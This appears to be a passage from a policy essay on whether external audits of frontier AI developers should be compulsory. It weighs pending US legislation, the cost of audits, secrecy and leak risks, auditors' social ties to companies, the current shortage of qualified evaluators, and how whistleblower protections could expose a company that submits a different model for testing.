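The US Congress has passed no law mandating outside testing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes first. American developers have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

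No law described here requires a developer to let an outsider repeat a particular published test and report whether the results match. The European code comes closest, but an evaluator could satisfy it by running entirely different tests.

### Should audits be compulsory?

The IAEA's voluntary audits work because a hospital with a wrong calibration benefits from finding out. An AI developer has less reason to volunteer the more it has to hide. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. An evaluator who knows the developer could end its access at any time may hesitate to publish damaging findings, even without a threat.

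Houston's experience suggests a middle course. Hospitals accept its audits because they want to take part in trials. Governments could similarly buy AI only from developers that accept audits, which Brundage and colleagues recommend especially for health and defence. Insurers could make audits a condition of cover. These conditions would have less effect on a company that uses its most dangerous models only internally, so they can't fully replace a legal duty to accept audits.

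Opponents of compulsory audits can point to the cost. Apollo Research's pilot takes six people four months, or two person-years, for one set of questions at one company. A leading developer can easily afford that, but a small one might not be able to. This is a reason to exempt small developers, and to use sealed tests where they are enough, since those take much less expert time.

The need for secrecy is a more serious objection. Every evaluator who sees a company's methods could leak them, which could help rivals or criminals. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some auditors see the most sensitive material, on site and under strict confidentiality agreements. They also suggest using AI to summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. These summaries would also need checking, especially if the company's own model wrote them. A sealed test would largely avoid the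 risk of leaks because it exposes very little.

Auditors may also become too close to the companies. Gyges quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of these employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. These rules are sensible but don't cover friendships or the hope of a future job.

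Medical physicists also belong to a small profession and often know the people they audit. That does little harm to a mailed audit, because a ratio of 0.94 is outside the limit regardless of how the auditor feels about the physicist. Sympathy can much more easily influence a judgement that the risk from a model is "low". The more an AI audit depends on such judgements, the more it matters who appoints and pays the auditor. A public body could collect a fee from all developers and assign the auditors itself, so that no developer could choose a lenient one.

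The shortage of auditors is probably the best argument against a broad legal duty right now. METR has people at Anthropic and assessments planned at OpenAI, so two of the leading developers already depend partly on the same small organisation. Reviewing each of the twelve companies with a framework once, on the scale of Apollo Research's pilot, would take 24 person-years. That is a small number of people, but they need rare skills, and developers want to hire them too. If a law required full audits immediately, companies would have to use whoever was available, and the audits could become what Brundage and colleagues call a "checkbox exercise".

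EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A legal duty could reasonably begin with the repeatable tests. Lawmakers could require each leading developer to accept a few sealed tests a year, chosen at random by an auditor the developer doesn't pay. They could add broader reviews as more people learn to do them.

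Even if tests were compulsory, a company could deceive its auditor by submitting one model and using another internally. No test of the submitted model would reveal the switch. The company's own staff would be most likely to know about it, so laws that protect whistleblowers, which Bommasani and colleagues also recommend, would probably do more against deliberate fraud than a better test.
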